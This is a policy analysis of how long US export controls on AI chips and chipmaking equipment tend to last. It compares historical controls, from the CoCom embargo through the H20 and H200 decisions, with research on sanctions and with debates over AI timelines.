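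Since Japan and the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict their equipment makers, the remaining dispute has been mainly about servicing. Machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron have already sold need regular maintenance, and American officials want that maintenance to stop at China's most advanced factories. According to Rhodium Group, BIS was considering in 2025 using the foreign direct product rule to force an end to it, and the MATCH Act now before Congress would set a deadline. The two companies argue that strict controls only help Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC replace them.

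The decision to sell the H200 to China weakened Washington's case to its allies for blocking sales of chipmaking machines there. Washington is letting Nvidia sell to China while asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales, which also exposes their governments to Chinese retaliation. The administration considers the policy consistent because the machines would help Huawei's suppliers compete with Nvidia.

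Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China, and in 2025 BIS was planning to withdraw the exemptions that let them do so without individual licenses. Chatham House connects this kind of unpredictability to the growth of "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments build computing capacity and models that they control. It thinks middle powers should be careful about relying on a system that Washington can change at will. Governments also pursue these projects because they want local jobs, control over their citizens' data and models that work well in their own languages.

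Southeast Asian countries have had the least time to adjust. Malaysia in particular attracted data centers that served Chinese tenants, including a large one in Johor that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor site. Malaysia now plans to warn its data centers about companies on American blacklists, and data center operators across Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

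Nanos and colleagues report that some operators are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. If Washington later grants Chinese tenants licenses, some of this capacity may already have gone to other customers, and lenders will want a higher return before they finance more.

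## What makes controls last or fall: the cases compared

This table ranks the controls by how long they stayed in force. For computers and AI chips, it shows how long a single limit lasted, because the controls themselves never ended.

| Control | Legal form | Why governments tightened | Why they loosened | Time in force | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom embargo | Informal agreement, applied through national laws | Korean War, invasion of Afghanistan | Détente, then the Soviet collapse | 45 years | The looser Wassenaar Arrangement |
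| Satellites as munitions | Statute without a waiver | Scandal over Chinese launches | Lost sales, little security benefit | 14 years | Statutory ban on exports to China |
| Encryption key limits | Agency rules | Access for spies and police | Foreign products, pressure from the House, failure of key recovery | About 8 years | Product reviews, weak settings in old software |
| Huawei on the Entity List | Agency listing, with conditions from Congress | Alleged sanctions violations, 5G security | Trade talks (some licenses only) | Over 5 years by the end of 2024 | The listing itself |
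| Stricter embargo on China | Allied agreement | Korean War | Allied defection | Under 5 years | CoCom's ordinary list |
| 7,000 MTOPS limit on computers | Agency rule | American computers in weapons laboratories | Faster processors, lobbying | 3½ years | Much higher limits |
| Presumption of denial for H100-class chips | Agency rule | Chinese military and AI progress | Lobbying, a 25% payment | Just over 3 years | Case-by-case licenses with a volume cap |
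| Gas pipeline sanctions | Presidential order | Martial law in Poland | Allied defiance | 11 months | CoCom's ordinary list |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | Diversion through other countries | New president, complaints from companies and allies | 4 months, before its main requirements applied | Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule |
| H20 license requirement | Letter to Nvidia | Fear of use in Chinese supercomputers | Lobbying, perhaps magnets | 96 days | A requirement that Commerce meets with licenses |
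| ZTE ban | Denial order | False statements to BIS | Xi's request, a settlement | 89 days | A compliance team |
| Chip-design software limits | Letters to suppliers | Slow magnet shipments | Magnet deal | About 6 weeks | Nothing |
| Affiliates rule | Agency rule | Evasion through subsidiaries | Rare-earth truce | About 6 weeks | A suspended rule |

Six of the thirteen controls lasted less than a year. So did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest AI models, which Bloomfield and Gordon say the government withdrew after 18 days. It covered all foreigners, including those living in the United States, so Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone.

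The executive branch could loosen nine of the thirteen controls on its own, and the six that fell within a year are all among those nine. The other three, on encryption, computers and H100-class chips, lasted at least three years. A control can therefore last even if it is easy to undo, but a president who has a reason to loosen it can do so without anyone else's agreement.

### What brought controls down

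Critics of most of these controls said that the target could buy the same thing elsewhere. They were right about encryption and largely right about satellites, but much less so about computers. Even where foreign substitutes existed, policy changed slowly. Washington kept its encryption limits in 1998 even though hundreds of foreign products were already on sale, and Congress loosened the satellite controls more than ten years after a French company began advertising satellites free of American parts. The critics' argument is weak so far for AI chips, because Huawei can match the quality of some American chips but can't make nearly enough of its own.

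Officials have less time to revise a threshold once ordinary products cross it. By 1999 they had to raise the computer limits or start treating desktop machines as supercomputers. AI chip limits have caused less trouble because most chips above them go into data centers. But Nvidia's best gaming cards already exceed a TPP of 4,800, so the same problem may be coming. That problem doesn't explain the H200 decision, because the H200 was not an ordinary product.

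Lost sales are a better explanation of who opposes a control than of when it ends. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that Cold War controls were stable because technology companies depended on the government. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. Federal purchases are now less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Almost half of Qualcomm's 2025 sales went to companies headquartered in China.

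That explains well why companies fight harder now, but it makes the Cold War sound more orderly than it was. American exporters, mostly selling computers, won about half the exceptions CoCom approved in the 1970s. It also doesn't explain why satellite makers, who lost orders and lobbied for years, had to wait until 2013. Companies seem to get their way fastest when one or two officials can grant what they want.

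It is also unclear how much the chip controls have harmed American companies. Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve research estimating that the companies lost more than $150 billion in market value. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. Both findings could be right, since share prices fall as soon as investors expect lower sales, while research budgets adjust slowly. Bloomfield and Gordon worry about this slower effect. Nvidia shows little sign of it yet, having doubled its revenue in a year while selling almost nothing in China.

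Bargaining with the target ended the ZTE ban, the software limits and the affiliates rule, and perhaps the H20 restriction. All four were less than four months old at the time. The pattern fits research on economic sanctions. *Ending Economic Coercion* (Krustev and Morgan 2011) argues that bargaining can't explain why some sanctions last so long, and that changes in a country's ruling coalition can't explain why others end so quickly. A new control is also easy to trade away, because few companies have reorganized around it and few officials have staked their reputations on it.

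The stricter embargo on China ended in 1957, and the pipeline sanctions in 1982, because allies broke with the United States. In both cases Washington was holding them to rules they had stopped accepting or had never accepted. The MATCH Act could produce a similar fight. It would cover ASML's immersion machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). Ma's article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which has an interest in the dispute but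 took the facts from Bloomberg and Reuters.

Allies have less power over finished AI chips, because none of them makes a real rival to Nvidia's. They can still weaken controls by adopting them late. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, while Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines between the American announcement and the allied ones.

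A change of president matters less than the history of the chip rules suggests. Of the six controls that fell within a year, all but the AI Diffusion Rule fell under the president who had imposed them. Clinton dropped encryption limits that his officials had defended three months earlier. Huawei's listing under Trump stayed in place under Biden, and CoCom lasted through ten presidencies.

Research on sanctions suggests the same. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, studied 47 sanctions and found that a change of leader in a democracy did not affect how long they lasted. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, also found that democracies' sanctions policies are relatively steady, even when a new leader has different supporters. But democracies were as likely as other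 countries to change trade policy under such a leader. Chip controls are both a security measure and a restriction on trade. Trump's H200 decision looks more like a change in trade policy, but he made it nearly a year into his term, after first tightening the rules.

### What kept controls in place

A statute preserves only what its text fixes. The satellite act fixed a category of goods and allowed no waiver, so the control lasted 14 years. The 1997 computer act fixed only a procedure for changing the limits, and the limits rose 27-fold while presidents followed it. Congress made it harder to take Huawei off the Entity List but did not restrict licenses, and most of the later loosening came through licenses.

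Lawfare has recommended flexible sanctions statutes because a target has little reason to change its behavior if nothing it does can bring relief. It cites the 2019 Caesar Act, which let the president lift sanctions on Syria after certifying that the country had met six conditions. Such flexibility works less well for a control meant to deny technology. China can't satisfy that kind of control by behaving better, so a clause letting the president lift it mainly helps companies and foreign governments that lobby for relief.

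Scandal led Congress to pass the satellite act within months in 1998, and the law lasted because repealing it required another majority with time to take it up. Anger over ZTE likewise helped produce the conditions on Huawei. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, sees a similar opening in the Nvidia affair and argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Lawmakers in a hurry, however, write broad rules, as they did with satellites.

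A shared view of the threat did more than any legal device to sustain CoCom, which never had a treaty. Americans largely agree about the threat from China. In a survey that IANS reported, 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred letting American companies sell. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) says that polling took place just after the November midterms, around the time the Nvidia scandal broke, so the figures may be somewhat high. Agreement on the threat doesn't settle which chips to sell, as the argument over the H200 showed.

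The allies see less danger. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes South Korea and Taiwan as worried about antagonizing China, and Japan as careful not to name China in its chip rules.

A control is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, but one company may then have an unusual amount to gain from a single decision, as Nvidia's lobbying over the H20 and H200 showed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers AI controls less credible than earlier ones because the technology belongs to private firms with legal duties to shareholders and creditors.

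### Controls that lasted

Most of the thirteen controls are in the table because something happened to them. Many entries on the Commerce Control List have never caused a dispute, and nobody writes their history. The table can therefore show how controls fall, but not how often they do.

The regimes that control nuclear and missile technology, by contrast, have lasted. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Both still operate, and Russia belongs to both. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) describes controls on weapons of mass destruction and military equipment as built over decades, and accuses the Trump administration of departing from that tradition to suit business. Even James Lewis, a persistent critic of controls on commercial goods, says in his CSIS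 essay that controls on proliferation technology matter for slowing Iran and North Korea, though they no longer hold back China.

The controls on the most advanced lithography machines are more recent. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, through changes of government in both the Netherlands and the United States.

None of these controls costs a large industry much of its income. Few customers need missile guidance parts, and ASML has other buyers for machines that no other company makes. Even rival governments would rather not see more countries build nuclear weapons. In his CEPA essay, Lewis also counts the controls on military jet engine components as a success, which he attributes to restricting know-how as well as parts.

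AI chips have a few of these advantages. Almost as few companies make them as make lithography machines, and buyers can't copy them. But China could be one of the world's largest markets for them, and they are useful to nearly every kind of business. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares controls on AI chips to those on chemical and biological ingredients. The comparison fits in that civilian and military buyers are hard to tell apart in both cases. But it is little help in judging the political pressure on chip controls, since no supplier of nerve-agent ingredients has Nvidia's revenue.

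A control can also last without working. North Korea built nuclear weapons while the nuclear controls were in force. The European Union has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but GIGA (2019), a German research institute, says the embargo now has practically no effect on European arms sales.

### How long sanctions last

Nobody has calculated how long export controls last on average, but political scientists have for economic sanctions. GIGA researchers collected 292 cases since 1990 and found that governments and international bodies had lifted about 85% of them by 2018. American sanctions lasted eight years on average. Fewer than half of all cases ended because the target made real concessions.

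Vlasova's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* uses a database of 1,325 sanctions between 1950 and 2022 to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments rarely lift sanctions. She points to a widening gap between the number in force and the number newly imposed. But that gap can widen even if every sanction ends on schedule. Suppose governments impose 10 sanctions a year and each lasts eight years, so that 80 are in force at any time. If they start imposing 30 a year, the total climbs to 240 over the next eight years, though each sanction still lasts eight. GIGA's figure is the better guide to how long a sanction lasts, though its data end before the wave of sanctions on Russia in 2022.

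The American average may also be unreliable, because one dispute could weigh heavily in it. In 2009 President Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court. If GIGA counts each country separately, that dispute accounts for almost a third of its 150 American cases.

Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, found that sanctions last longer when the government changes its goals along the way or invests in monitoring, and end sooner when it states clearly what would end them. By that standard, the chip controls should last a long time in some form, because officials have justified them by citing weapons programs, the size of the American lead and China's dependence on American technology, and have never said what China could do to end them. GIGA found expiry dates in only 5% of American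 sanctions decisions, so the 18-month limit in the AI Overwatch Act is unusual.

Sanctions also seldom end in one step. Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How Do International Sanctions End?*, criticize bargaining models for leaving out the back and forth between easing, stagnation and renewed pressure. That pattern fairly describes the chip rules since 2025.

### Three readings of the record

Lewis calls controls on industrial goods "a relic" of the Cold War and argues that they push other countries to build replacements and leave American companies with a smaller market. Besides satellites, encryption and computers, he cites machine tools and drones. He says tighter controls after the Toshiba affair drove American machine-tool makers out of business, and he notes that Turkey began making drones after the United States refused to sell it any.

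Encryption is the case that best supports Lewis's argument. In his other cases, an American industry declined or a foreign one grew after a control, but he doesn't compare them with similar industries that faced no controls. American machine-tool makers already had strong Japanese competitors, since a Japanese company made the illegal sale. Armed drones are weapons, so they provide little evidence about commercial goods. Lewis also accepts that blocking sales of chipmaking equipment set China back years, so his position is narrower than his title, *The End of Export Controls*, suggests.

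A control can survive even where he is right about the harm. The satellite rules hurt American companies but lasted 14 years. The H20 restriction ended after 96 days, before it had time to do lasting damage to Nvidia's position.

Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to weaken over time as targets adapt and allies drift away. This prediction fits the chip rules themselves, which BIS tightened in November, as poorly as it fit CoCom's. It has more support as a prediction about the controls' effects. Lind and Mastanduno cite Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, and suggest that scarcity may be making Chinese companies more inventive. But both examples partly reflect leaks, and they are a poor test of what scarcity does because the controls never shut off the supply.

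Morrison Foerster, advising companies that have to comply, sees an uneven trend toward stricter chip rules. That holds for the reach of the rules, but the picture is different for the most powerful chip that a Chinese company could legally buy:

| Period | Best legal Nvidia chip for China | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| To October 2023 | H800 | About 15,840 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | None without a license that officials were refusing | – |
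| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a license | 2,368 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a license | 15,840 |

In raw processing power, the ceiling is back where it was in 2023, and the H200 doesn't have the H800's slowed links. Relative to the best American chips, the ceiling is lower than it was then, because Nvidia has moved on to Blackwell. The lawyers describe a real trend in how many transactions need permission, but how often officials grant it has gone up and down.

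### How long is long enough

The satellite rule lasted fourteen years, which might be far longer than a chip control needs. If the aim is to hold a lead during a few decisive years for AI, a control that lasts until 2029 could succeed even if a president then abolishes it. But the 2022 policy implied that the aim was to keep China behind permanently, and a control with that aim would be needed indefinitely.

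Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts that a strict blockade makes sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, is only a few years away and depends on chips that only the United States can supply. A short delay for China would then give the United States a permanent advantage. But in February 2026 Brookings judged that AI progress had stalled, that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that Chinese companies were doing well on Chinese chips. Under those conditions, strict controls would make American companies lose the high end of the world's biggest chip market for very little benefit. A month earlier in *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan, who announced the 2022 policy, and Tal Feldman had also considered how the pace of AI should affect the controls. They recommended that,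 if superintelligence is achievable, the government tighten the controls as far as it could enforce them.

The claim of a plateau has not held up. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. Rhodium Group now puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, at the center of the debate over chip controls.

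Brookings' best example has also weakened. Brookings cited a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI, as proof that Chinese companies could rely on Chinese chips. Nine months later, people familiar with Z.AI said the American rule on renting chips abroad could delay its next flagship model.

Not everyone expects a short decisive period. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is advancing quickly but argue that organizations will take much longer to change how they work. If they are right, an advantage in computing power would bring its benefits over decades, and a control would have to last about as long as CoCom to make much difference. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* expresses doubt that a lead in AI lasts long before competitors catch up. People who expect a slow transition therefore have some reason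 to be more skeptical of chip controls, as Brookings was, or to want far more durable ones.

The eight-year average for American sanctions gives a rough estimate of a control's chance of lasting. If a control were equally likely to end at any moment and lasted eight years on average, its chance of surviving *t* years would be e^(−t/8), or 78% for two years and 17% for fourteen. New controls probably do worse. The formula implies that 12% end in their first year, while six of the thirteen in the table did, though the table leans toward reversals. The main AI chip thresholds have already lasted more than a year.

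If export controls matter most during a short decisive period, a gap in them can do more damage than an early end. Chips last for years, so those China buys in 2026 will still be running in 2028. By May 2026, Commerce had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies. If each was roughly equal to an H100, together they would have added about 30% to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China could use. Beijing kept most of them out, which was lucky for Washington.

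Renting is easier to reverse than selling, because a ban on it removes computing power that Chinese companies already use. Lewis noticed something similar about spy-quality satellite images, which Washington preferred to sell as a service because that gave it more control over who used them. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building the same kind of control into the chips, which would need regular authorization to keep running. A government could then correct a mistake after the sale, but Chinese buyers, who already worry about the next cut-off, would have one more reason to prefer Huawei.
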